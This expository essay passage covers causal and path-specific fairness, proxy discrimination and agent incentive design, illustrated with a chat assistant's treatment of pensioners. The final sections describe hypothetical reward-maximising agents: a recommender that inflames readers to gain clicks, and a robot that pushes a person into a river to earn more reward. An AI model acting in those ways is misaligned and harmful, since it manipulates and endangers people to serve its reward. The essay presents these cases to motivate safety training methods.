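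A developer who wants to eliminate sneers should count those. She can do so by measuring the direct effect with the need for caution at T(1) instead of T(0), which gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect of adding the mention minus the direct effect of removing it, which here is −0.12.

With the same assistant, the direct effect a tester finds depends on the value at which she holds T. If she tries only harmless requests for recipes, she will find no direct effect, and if she tries only requests that call for a warning, she will find one of 0.4. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin is held at zero, its level without treatment, the drug has no direct effect on this patient, though it would have one at any higher level.

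### Choosing the forbidden paths

Pearl extends the idea from the direct arrow to any set of paths. We mark the arrows on the chosen paths and rewrite each equation so that its inputs along marked arrows take the values that result from the mention, while its other inputs take the values they would have had without it. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the mention in this rewritten model.

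Pearl describes this as switching paths off rather than fixing variables. In his example, a drug company wants to know how well a drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. The company wants to remove the arrow from the drug to the headache. Setting "headache" to zero for every patient gives the wrong answer, because people also get headaches for other reasons. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop an assistant from sneering at pensioners doesn't want to fix the tone of all replies, because the assistant should still be able to object to abuse.

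Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, used path-specific effects to define a norm for decisions about individuals. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had their sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the Berkeley admissions example, they treat the path from gender to admission through choice of department as fair and a direct path as unfair.

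Their method corrects the inputs to a decision. Suppose a developer forbids both the direct path and the path through T, and a user who mentions pensioners asks about a long hike in the desert, with T = 0.9. According to the equations, the mention contributed 0.2 to T and the hike contributed 0.7. The correction removes the 0.2 and keeps the 0.7, and the reply scores 0.15 lower (0.05 for the direct path and 0.10 for the path through T). An earlier method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser limits the unfair effect during training, but then has to average over every variable on an unfair path. Applied here, it would discard the fact that this request is about a desert.

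Losing information can greatly reduce accuracy. On a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, Chiappa and Gillam forbade the direct effect of sex and the paths through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's approach reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Correcting the inputs kept it at around 80%, although longer training lowered it to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier. Chiappa and Gillam also tested their method on Berkeley data to which they had added a bias against women. It scored 67.1%, close to the 67.9% they got by predicting from the department alone.

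Counterfactual fairness forbids every path, so a person's group must make no difference to the prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that the simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that the group doesn't influence. In the running example, those are the forum and the abuse, so the assistant could object to insults but would have to ignore the need for caution.

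*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) relates this definition to others through a general norm that leaves open which paths are forbidden and what is known about the person. If all paths are forbidden and all the person's recorded attributes are known, the result is counterfactual fairness. If only the direct arrow is forbidden, it is a norm against direct discrimination. Forbidding all paths requires only that their combined effect be zero, so the assistant that offsets its warnings with flattery passes. To exclude that assistant as well, a developer has to forbid the direct path separately.

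### Is it necessary to forbid every path?

In one of Kusner and colleagues' own examples of counterfactual fairness, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of a certain race also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Counterfactual fairness rightly forbids pricing by colour alone, which would charge them more.

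Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, answers with another case about driving. A transport department measures people's driving ability, predicts how many accidents they will have and issues licences accordingly. A severe visual impairment reduces driving ability, so someone who has one would have received a better prediction with normal sight. The department violates counterfactual fairness, yet hardly anyone would call its decision unfair. Beigang concludes that counterfactual fairness isn't necessary for fairness.

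This seems right to me, and it applies to the heat warning too.

Path-specific fairness already allows for such cases, since the department can declare the path through driving ability permissible. Beigang instead proposes limiting the size of the influence. Under his "causal relevance fairness", a protected attribute may affect a prediction no more than it affects the thing predicted. If race has no effect on accidents, it must have none on the premium, and the criterion agrees with counterfactual fairness. A visual impairment does affect accidents, so it may affect the prediction to the same extent.

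Such a limit would be a useful addition to a norm about paths. Suppose that heat is slightly more dangerous for pensioners than for students, and an assistant responds with a ten-paragraph lecture. The entire effect follows the permitted path G→T→D, so a norm that only names paths would not forbid the lecture. Beigang's criterion would let the warning grow only as much as the actual risk does.

The limit is less attractive when the real effect results from an injustice. Kusner and colleagues discuss borrowers who default more often because prejudiced employers won't hire them. Group membership does affect repayment in this case, so Beigang's criterion would let a lender pass the disadvantage on, while counterfactual fairness would not. Anyone applying either criterion therefore has to ask why the attribute matters. The heat warning seems acceptable partly because heat is harder on older people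 without anyone having wronged them.

### When such effects can be estimated

A developer can't look up D(1, T(0)) in a log, because no message both contains the mention and calls for as much caution as it would without it. If the graph is right and the log records T and C, however, she can calculate the average:

```
average of D(1, T(0)) =
    sum over t and c of
    E[D | G=1, T=t, C=c] * P(T=t | G=0) * P(C=c)
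```

She takes the replies to messages with a mention, groups the messages by how much caution they call for and whether they are abusive, and averages the scores for each combination. She then weights these averages as if T had the same distribution as in messages without a mention. This works only if the log contains every combination she needs.

It also fails if the log omits a common cause of T and D. For example, some users might write in obvious distress, which calls for more caution and also makes the assistant gentler. At any given level of caution, a message without the mention is then more likely to come from someone in distress. Because the assistant answers these messages more gently, the mention looks more harmful than it is. Adding mentions to messages at random would reveal the total effect of 0.15, but not how much of it is direct.

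An effect is non-identifiable when the available data cannot determine it. Chiappa and Gillam suggest that one could fit a model with a hidden variable to the data. Wu and colleagues object that two causal models can fit the same data equally well and imply very different effects, so a good fit doesn't show which model is right. They instead calculate the smallest and largest effects compatible with the data.

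Some path-specific effects are non-identifiable even when no variables are hidden. Pearl gave an example and left open the general question of when this happens. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered it in 2005, and the following small graph illustrates their condition.

```
G → H → D
    H → W → D
```

H is whether the assistant takes the user to be frail, W is whether it gives a warning, and D is now whether the reply is condescending. The developer permits G→H→W→D, since frail people may need warnings, but forbids G→H→D, the path by which the assistant talks down to them. To measure only the forbidden effect, she has to determine D using the value H has with the mention, and W using the value H would have without it. She therefore needs to know both values of H for the same message.

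Suppose the assistant takes 20% of users to be frail without the mention and 60% with it. It warns 80% of the users it thinks frail and 20% of the others. A reply is condescending if the assistant both thinks the user frail and gives a warning, so the rate rises from 16% to 48%. Two quite different assistants could produce these figures:

- A consistent assistant still thinks the original 20% frail when they mention pensioners, and adds another 40%.
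- A contrary assistant changes its mind about the original 20% and thinks 60% of all users, none of them from that group, frail instead.

For the consistent assistant, the combination the developer needs gives 20% × 80% + 40% × 20% = 24%, so the forbidden path adds 8 points to the 16%. For the contrary assistant, it gives 60% × 20% = 12%, so the forbidden path subtracts 4 points. The developer can't distinguish the two assistants from any log, or from an experiment that gives each message to the assistant only once, with or without the mention.

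Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable like H a recanting witness, after someone who tells one story and then takes it back. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), a variable is a recanting witness if the cause influences it along a chosen path and it influences the outcome along both a chosen path and one that isn't chosen. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports that if a graph has no hidden variables and its noise terms are independent, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

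Some path-specific effects can still be estimated when there is a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes a graph with four paths, two of which run through the witness. The effects along those two can't be estimated separately, but their sum can, as can the effect along each of the other paths. Here the sum is 32 points for both assistants. Newer work deals with the harder case of missing variables. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) covers unmeasured witnesses, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy variables to handle unmeasured confounding when estimating the effect along a path that avoids the witness.

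Pearl notes that measuring a patient's natural response would require testing the same person with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible. But a tester can give an AI assistant the same message with and without the mention, using the same random numbers to generate both replies. If she can tell in both runs whether it takes the user to be frail, she can distinguish the consistent assistant from the contrary one. However, H is internal to the assistant, and its replies may not show it.

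### Removing chosen effects from generated text

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies path-specific norms to what language models write. In its main example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment service. She gives a model each person's sex and age and asks for a story that includes education, employment and salary. She wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but accepts differences that arise through education.

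The method works without retraining the language model. One program identifies the variables in the request, and another uses survey data to estimate how they are distributed in the population. The user accepts a causal graph, which may come from a library or a language model, and selects the effects to remove. The system then adjusts the population data, causes before effects. For example, when it changes a person's sex in the equation for salary, someone who earned more than 70% of comparable people still does. Finally, it draws a complete set of values from the adjusted data and instructs the language model to write a story with exactly those values.

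The user can exempt paths by naming variables as a "business necessity", a term from discrimination law for criteria that an employer may justifiably use even if they disadvantage one group. A path is exempt if it passes through at least one named variable. Naming education exempts sex→education→salary and sex→education→employment→salary, but not sex→employment→salary.

Okanović and colleagues give a condition, called backward closure, that guarantees the permitted effects are identifiable. If a named variable has a direct cause that sex influences, the user must name that cause too. Naming education alone meets the condition, but naming employment alone doesn't, because sex influences education and education influences employment. The recanting witness problem would arise again, since education would lie on both a permitted path (sex→education→employment→salary) and a forbidden one (sex→education→salary).

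The system still accepts such choices because it makes the stronger assumption that people keep their rank when a cause changes. In the frailty example, this means assuming that the assistant is the consistent one.

When all effects of sex are removed, the distribution of education, employment and salary is provably the same for both sexes at any given age. Likewise, if a user supplies a person's age, education, employment and salary and asks for their sex, the answer depends only on the age.

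Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four open-weight models of 4 to 31 billion parameters, on three large US surveys and a synthetic population whose true effects they knew. Each dataset had 8,192 records. One of the four models, Qwen3.8-27B, also read all the stories and extracted the attributes, and the researchers used these to estimate the effects again. The table shows average effect sizes in percentage points for the last attribute in each sequence, such as salary or diabetes, with no exemptions.

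| What the user removed | Measured effect | In the population data | In the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | direct | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | indirect | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | spurious | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All of them | overall gap | 6.56 | 0.54 |

Across all targets, the selected effect shrank in 169 of 176 comparisons, and the seven exceptions were effects that were already below 0.8 points. With education exempt, removing everything else reduced the salary gap in the synthetic population from 9.27 points to 4.15. Some of the remaining gap is the part the analyst chose to keep, but the measurements don't separate it from effects the method failed to remove. Okanović and colleagues generated the stories only once per setting, so their confidence intervals don't cover variation between runs.

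These are good results for a system that writes profiles, but they are little evidence of the models' own dispositions. The fairness comes from the values the system draws before the model writes anything, and the experiment mainly confirms that the models copy those values correctly between 98.7% and 99.99% of the time. A developer could use the same approach for the pensioners only if another program decided how negative each reply should be.

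The model can also invent details that the graph leaves out. In a sample story written after all effects of sex on salary were removed, Martha spends her afternoons gardening and works part-time as a library assistant. One story can't establish a bias, and her low salary is a legitimate draw from the adjusted data. But the graph has no variable for hobbies or job titles, so the method would not detect a pattern in which most of the women gardened and most of the men repaired cars. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee text free of stereotypes.

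### Does the graph only move the dispute?

One objection to this approach is that it answers no moral question. It only moves the argument from whether Berkeley's admissions were fair to whether the arrow from gender to department is fair. Loftus and colleagues call it a "judgement call" to treat that path as acceptable. The researchers who first analysed the admissions data did not consider the matter settled either, and wrote that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

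Some researchers count the spurious effect as a kind of discrimination. Loftus and colleagues disagree, because the protected attribute doesn't cause the decision. They add that anyone who finds the result unfair should treat the common cause as another protected attribute. In the running example, this would raise the clear question of whether the assistant may treat users of the politics board worse.

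The usual reply is that the graph makes the dispute explicit. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes building regulation on this. Before using a system, a bank would have to publish a graph with each path labelled as allowed or disallowed, and it could not decide afterwards that its model had really been relying on education. Auditors would then measure how many decisions change when gender changes along the disallowed paths only.

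Two experts drew up the graph for a trial on synthetic loan applicants. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With only two people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the moral labels needn't be much more contentious than the facts.

The trial also showed that an institution could abuse the scheme by leaving an arrow out of its graph. In data with deliberate direct discrimination against women, 43% of decisions changed along the disallowed path, but the figure fell to 1.2% when Kareem and Çeliktaş omitted the direct arrow. So an auditor can't check a bank against the bank's own graph without first checking the graph.

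Honest people can also draw different graphs. Okanović and colleagues asked a recent OpenAI model to propose graphs for twelve cases, and it matched the reference exactly in 85% of attempts. One case where it often differed was about content moderation, with the author's language as the protected attribute. In the reference graph, language influences what people write about, which in turn influences whether a moderator removes the post. In several of the model's answers, the topic was merely correlated with language. Okanović and colleagues consider both graphs defensible, depending on whether "message content" refers to the finished text or to what the author had meant to say. The same difference in removal rates would count as an indirect effect in the reference graph and as a spurious one in the model's.

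I think the reply succeeds as long as the variables have definitions that outsiders can check. "The path through T is permitted" is precise, but what it allows depends on who decides what calls for caution. If T records whatever the assistant considers risky, then an assistant that thinks programming is too much for a pensioner can discourage them and still satisfy the rule. The developer has to define T by something other than the assistant's opinion, such as medical advice about heat.

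## Proxies: when the feature in the rule only stands for what matters

A developer who writes a rule about the word "pensioner" is presumably worried about how the assistant treats older people. The word is only a proxy for them, and a rule based on a proxy can fail in two ways.

The word may pick out the wrong messages. Suppose pensioners write 100 of 1,000 messages but use the word in only 20 of them, while other people, such as daughters asking on their mothers' behalf, use it in 60. The rule then covers 80 messages and misses 80 of the 100 that pensioners wrote. The developer can reduce this error with a better detector, perhaps one that recognizes "my state pension" or reads the user's age from a profile.

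The assistant may also obey the rule but react to a different proxy. For example, it might reply curtly to users who write in a regional dialect that few people under sixty still write. Its replies don't depend on the word "pensioner" or on the age in the profile, so it would pass any test in which the developer changed only those. Older users who write in the dialect would still get worse answers. A better detector might reveal the problem in a log, but fixing it requires changing how the assistant reacts to the dialect.

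### What makes a dialect a proxy for age?

People who warn against proxies don't all mean the same thing by the word. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares their definitions and finds that some are based on statistical dependence, some on causal effects and some on intentions. Whether the dialect counts as a proxy depends on which definition we use.

In the statistical sense, the dialect is a proxy for age if it carries information about age, as it would if 30% of older users and 2% of the others wrote in it. Whether it does depends on which population we count. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. Similarly, our dialect might be a proxy for age in a county where young people have stopped speaking it, but not in the next county, where everyone speaks it.

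This meaning also covers far too much, since almost everything correlates a little with age or race. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to accuse a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia of using a proxy for race. One stricter definition requires the proxy and the attribute to predict each other. This excludes the dialect, because most older users don't write in it. But it also excludes a locker number in a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, even though the number perfectly predicts the user's sex.

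A causal definition can depend on what influences the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues count a variable as a proxy only if the protected attribute influences it and we choose to label it as one. That makes the dialect a proxy for year of birth but not for drawing a pension, because retiring doesn't lead people to adopt the dialect. Tschantz doubts that the attribute has to influence the proxy, giving the example of an employer who wants to avoid staff with expensive healthcare. The employer could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness predicts low healthcare costs because good health causes both, though neither causes the other.

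Another causal question is whether the dialect affects the assistant's reply. Tschantz thinks proxy discrimination generally requires such an effect. If the assistant ignores the dialect, it doesn't matter how well the dialect reveals age.

Intentions come in when we ask why the dialect has its effect. Consider three assistants that are equally curt to people who write in it:

- A developer who wanted fewer older customers built the first one to be curt to them.
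- The second learned from transcripts of human agents who were impatient with older people, and the dialect helped it to predict when they would be.
- The third misunderstands the dialect and fires off short questions. It would do so even if all the speakers were twenty.

The correlation with age and the effect on the reply are the same in all three cases, but only the first involves an intention to reach older people. The second is an example of what Tschantz calls capacity induced use, in which a system uses a feature because the feature reveals the attribute. The third involves neither that intention nor capacity induced use, but its older users are no better off than those in the other two cases.

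To tell the second assistant from the third, the developer could retrain each on data in which the dialect is equally common at all ages. If the curtness disappears, the link with age caused it. Tschantz suggests experiments of this kind but warns that there is no standard way to remove such a link from data. An easier test is to give the system the user's age as an extra input and see whether it relies less on the dialect. This test can also mislead, because if two inputs are equally informative, ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large weights, gives each half the weight, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

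Which of these meanings a developer needs depends on what she objects to. If she objects to bad service for older users, she has to repair all three assistants, but the third needs no repair if her objection is to doing indirectly what the rule forbids doing directly. Tschantz doesn't choose among the meanings, and concludes that a precise ban on proxy discrimination would either be artificially narrow or "disallow almost all classification". A rule like "don't use proxies for age" is therefore not much use, but a developer can at least check compliance with one that specifies the dialect and what it may not influence.

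### Cancelling the influence of a proxy

By the definition of Kilbertus and colleagues, a predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if its distribution stays the same whatever value we give the proxy P from outside. For any two values p and p′, then,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

This has the same form as the third reading of the rule about pensioners, with the dialect in place of the mention. It fits what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, under which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the decision along any path that doesn't pass through a proxy.

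They work out what the definition requires in a small linear model. To apply the model to the dialect case, suppose the assistant replies curtly when a message looks careless, and judges carelessness partly by how many words a spelling checker flags. Let A be 1 for older users and 0 for others, P the number of dialect words, X the number of flagged words and R the curtness of the reply.

```
P = α_P*A + N_P
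X = α_X*A + β*P + N_X
R = λ_P*P + λ_X*X
```

Older users write α_P more dialect words than other people, and each dialect word adds β flags. They also get α_X flags for other reasons, such as small keys. The developer can't change any of this, but she can choose the weights λ_P and λ_X.

Now set the number of dialect words to p from outside. The first equation becomes P = p, and substituting the second into the third gives

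```
R = λ_P*p + λ_X*(α_X*A + β*p + N_X)
  = (λ_P + λ_X*β)*p + λ_X*(α_X*A + N_X)
```

The value p appears only in the first term, so R has the same distribution for every p exactly when λ_P + λ_X·β = 0. The condition is therefore

λ_P = −λ_X·β,

and the score becomes R = λ_X·(X − β·P). In other words, the assistant counts the flagged words and subtracts the number that the dialect accounts for.

As an invented example, let α_P = 4, α_X = 1, β = 0.5 and λ_X = 0.2. The table compares three weights on the dialect.

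| Weight on dialect words (λ_P) | Change in curtness from ten extra dialect words | Average gap between older and other users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dialect deleted from the inputs) | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 (dialect cancelled) | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.125 (β estimated from a log) | −0.25 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the assistant no longer counts dialect words, but the spelling checker still flags some of them. Ten dialect words add five flags, which make the reply one point curter. In the second row, the negative weight on dialect words cancels that point. The assistant therefore has to count dialect words to remove their effect on the reply, and a developer who deletes that feature can't make the correction.

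A gap of 0.2 remains in the second row because older users make more typing errors. The benevolent viewpoint allows this gap. To remove it, the developer would have to subtract 0.2·A, so the assistant would need data on which users are old. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that a predictor without access to the attribute can't cancel its influence this way. It may have to drop X altogether and lose any other information the flags carry.

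The third row shows what can happen if the developer estimates β from a log. Suppose half the users are older and the noise in P has a variance of 4. A straight line fitted to flags against dialect words has a slope of 0.625 rather than 0.5, because age raises both. If she uses that slope, she overcorrects, and people can get friendlier replies by adding dialect words. Kilbertus and colleagues show that the log gives the right slope if age directly influences either flags or dialect words, but not both. In this example, the developer could instead fit separate lines for older users and everyone else, or paste dialect words into some messages and count the extra flags.

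### When is it enough to delete the proxy?

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving the proxy out of a predictor avoids proxy discrimination if no directed path runs from the proxy to any of the other features, so the proxy doesn't causally affect them. In the linear model, this means β = 0. For example, an assistant that judged carelessness by the time of day instead of spelling could safely ignore dialect, because writing in dialect doesn't change the time of day.

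That guarantee covers only the dialect. If older users tend to write early in the morning and the assistant is curt before eight, they get curter replies than other people, but the assistant still exhibits no proxy discrimination based on the dialect. According to Tschantz, researchers put little trust in hiding a sensitive attribute, because a learning system can recreate it from its other inputs. It may do so by combining features that don't look suspicious on their own. The language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better once we know which country the home is in. A developer who deletes suspicious features one at a time could miss that pair.

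For a language model, it's not obvious how to delete the dialect, since it is part of the wording of each message rather than a separate column in a table. The developer could translate each message into the standard language before the assistant reads it. That would remove the dialect words and the flags they cause, but a clumsy translation may lose part of what the user meant, and older users would then get worse answers because of the translation.

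### What would it mean to change someone's race or sex?

Changing a writer's race or sex is harder to imagine than rewriting a message without its dialect, and some scholars doubt that the idea makes sense. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe a split between Pearl, who allows suppositions such as "if they had been white" without saying how this would come about, and the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins, who allow only well-defined interventions, such as changing the name on a résumé.

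Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) argues that the trouble is often too many possible interventions on race. One could change a person's appearance, how others see her, or whether she lives in a society with racial disparities, and each change would have different effects. A woman who didn't get a job last week presumably isn't asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, in which case she might never have applied.

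Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more radical objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* Direct and indirect effects make sense only if a causal graph is modular, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for sex and race, because many of the things that a graph shows as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

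They explain this with religion. Mass and the Pope's role are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Someone might instead treat them as effects, drawing arrows from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and "believes the Pope is infallible". By modularity, we could then move all Catholics to a Saturday service at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but that doesn't make Mass and Catholicism separate things in society at large. Similarly, drawing a pension is part of being a pensioner, so it is hard to say how an assistant would treat a pensioner who had never had one.

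In the Berkeley graph, the arrow from sex to department stands for the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that "math is a male-y thing" and that this association is part of the social meaning of sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue for this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who turns down people with attached earlobes, perhaps because a childhood bully had them, is being irrational and unkind. But we wouldn't call it discrimination in the sense that worries us about sex, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. That would change if people with attached earlobes had grown up hearing that mathematics wasn't for them. So the "direct effect of sex" is troubling only because of the patterns that the graph shows as indirect effects, and they conclude that separating direct from indirect effects has little justification. They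 would prefer diagrams of what makes up a social category, which people could use to argue about which treatment of its members is fair.

If this objection is right, it is a problem for norms about paths. The earlobe example explains why a direct effect of sex is more serious than a direct effect of some arbitrary trait, but it doesn't show that the effect of sex can't be measured. Whether a mathematics department rejects more applicants when their forms list them as female is a question about the world as it is, because changing one form doesn't change the male image of mathematics. The objection is stronger against questions such as how the department would treat women if as many women as men applied, because being a woman might mean something else in that world.

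### Perceptions and signals

One reply is to change what the decision-maker believes about the person instead of changing the person. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effects of perceived race or sex instead of the actual trait. This also lets researchers date the cause, and Greiner, in a short blog post called *Timing Is Everything*, suggests using the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. A researcher studying a prosecutor can then treat whatever was settled before that moment as background and whatever comes later as a possible effect.

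Weinberger accepts that employers act on what they perceive but thinks the proposal requires details that don't matter. We can judge whether a firm discriminates without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race. Perceived race also can't simply replace race in the graph, because an applicant may lack qualifications as a result of earlier discrimination, which this employer's perception of her didn't cause.

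His alternative is to manipulate a signal. Take a category C such as race, a signal S such as a name, and an outcome Y such as an invitation to an interview. The experimenter changes S to the value it would probably have had if C had been different, and observes Y. The new name can't be arbitrary, because she is interested in names only for what they signal. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with typically black or typically white names, and the names affected callbacks. They had chosen the names from birth records and then asked people which race each one suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't perceive them as black names, although the records showed that they were disproportionately given to black children.

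This doesn't reduce race to its signals. Weinberger compares it to the market for paintings, where an original sells for far more than a near-perfect forgery. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but one can change what buyers hear about it. The value of authenticity is a social construct, but buyers still want an authentic painting rather than a convincing label.

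Weinberger uses the same idea against an earlier version of the objection. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann argued that the counterfactual approach to discrimination is mistaken for reasons other than the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. She imagined a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would not learn why Royals are privileged. Weinberger agrees that lending a commoner a cape won't explain this, but it would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement.

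Weinberger grants that such tests cannot settle some cases. Suppose a firm dismisses a man for being married to a man. He would have kept his job if he had been a woman married to a man, which suggests discrimination by sex. But he would still have lost it if he had been a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. No experiment can determine which comparison to make, because that depends on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex and on why the law protects sex.

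*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) tries to keep race itself as a cause by treating it as an abstraction of lower-level features. This seems a promising compromise because a researcher can then say openly which features she counts as part of race, though she still has to defend her choice of features.

### Names that also signal class

Weinberger treats names on job applications as the easy case. He counts a difference in callbacks as evidence of racial discrimination, provided there is a compelling argument that the names differ in what they reveal about race and not about other features. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites several studies in which typically black names also triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records.

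Suppose an employer invites 10% of applicants with typically white names to interview and 6% of those with typically black names. A researcher then adds a line to every résumé that signals a middle-class background and a clean record, and the rates become 10% and 9%. The effect of perceived race is one point if beliefs about class are a confounder, a separate matter that the name also signals. But if those beliefs are part of what the employer perceives when he perceives race, the effect is four points, and the added line has removed most of what the researcher set out to measure.

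Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that perceiving someone's race probably involves beliefs about class. They suspect that researchers who adjust for class often rely on an unstated moral view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. They want researchers to state and defend such views, but they don't think tests of discrimination are impossible or misguided.

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. A name may suggest class directly, as some names do among white applicants, or only because it suggests race. A researcher could compare names that people associate with the same race but different classes. If callbacks differ little between them, class on its own is unlikely to explain the gap. The experiment would not settle whether an employer who thinks "black, therefore probably poor" is discriminating by race. It's hard to see why he wouldn't be, since he would not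 have thought the applicant poor if he had thought him white.

A developer can sometimes avoid this dispute. In OpenAI's example of the proof by Mike or Maria, the name may suggest the student's sex, origin and class, but none of these affects whether the proof is correct. The developer can therefore forbid any use of the name in marking, without needing a theory of gender. The problem is harder when some of what the name suggests is relevant. If Mildred asks the assistant to plan a long walk in August, her name is a hint that she may be old, and heat is more dangerous for older people. The developer could allow the assistant to use that hint only for warnings about heat. It would probably be better for the assistant to ask Mildred how old she is, or to mention the heat to everyone.

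## Rules about means: what an agent may not use to reach its goal

The norms about pensioners, loans and admissions limit what may influence a decision. Developers may also want to limit what a system influences. Suppose a company runs a recommender, a program that chooses posts for people to read and receives a reward for every click. The company doesn't want the recommender to manipulate users.

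The surface rule "never change a user's opinions" forbids too much, since anyone who reads an accurate report about a corrupt mayor will probably think less of the mayor. The company could instead leave opinions out of the reward and count only clicks, but this forbids too little. If angry people click more, the recommender still gains by making people angry. The company presumably means that the recommender must not change opinions as a means to getting clicks. The report may change what people think of the mayor, as long as the recommender doesn't choose it because that change would lead to more clicks.

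### Which variables are worth controlling?

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs that mark some variables as the agent's decisions and others as utilities, whose sum the agent maximizes. An arrow into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable before it chooses. A decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, which determines what it does given what it observes. A simplified version of their recommender example looks like this, with the post as the decision and clicks as the utility:

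```
opinions before → post
opinions before → opinions after
post → opinions after → clicks
post → clicks
```

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its utility depends on how its decision affects that variable. To check this for a user's opinions, we take an optimal policy and keep the post it selects, but let the opinions develop as if the user had seen a different post. The incentive exists if this changes the expected number of clicks for every optimal policy. In Pearl's terms, the change is an indirect effect of the post on clicks through opinions.

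Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a utility. The recommender has no incentive to control the opinions people arrive with, because it can't change them. If late reading delays people's bedtimes but bedtimes don't affect clicks, it has no incentive to control bedtimes either. Opinions after reading do lie on such a path, even though the reward counts only clicks. The test shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is.

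Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer increase its reward. The model has to predict what the user would click on with their original opinions, so they propose training it on posts that people saw individually. Otherwise the predictions might reflect how earlier posts changed the user's opinions.

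### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a general training method. The designer first decides which part of the environment is delicate. A delicate state is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily damaged by deliberate action). Political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to specify which opinions its users should have. The price of an asset can be another, because the law may forbid deliberately moving it.

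The designer then chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate state would develop if the agent took it. Training scores every action by the reward it would earn if the delicate state had developed in that way, while everything else responds to the actual action. If *a* is an action, *d* the default, Z the delicate state and U the reward, then

score of *a* = average of U(*a*, Z(*d*)).

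Apart from a constant, this is the path-specific effect of the action along the paths that avoid the delicate state. The agent can't raise its score by changing opinions, because the score uses the opinions that would have resulted from the default.

Suppose the recommender has to choose between a report on the mayor and a rant about him. Tomorrow all readers will see the same new post, which angry readers click with probability 0.9 and calm readers with probability 0.4.

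| | Report | Rant |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per reader today | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers who are angry tomorrow | 10% | 60% |
| Clicks per reader tomorrow | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Path-specific reward (default: report) | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Under the ordinary reward, the recommender chooses the rant, which loses a few clicks today but gains more tomorrow by making people angry. The path-specific reward counts tomorrow's clicks as if only 10% of readers were angry. The rant then scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the recommender chooses the report. The report still makes some people angry, so a rule against changing opinions would also forbid it.

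An agent trained this way can still respond to the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a robot fetching an ice-cream cone before it melts. The robot gets a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

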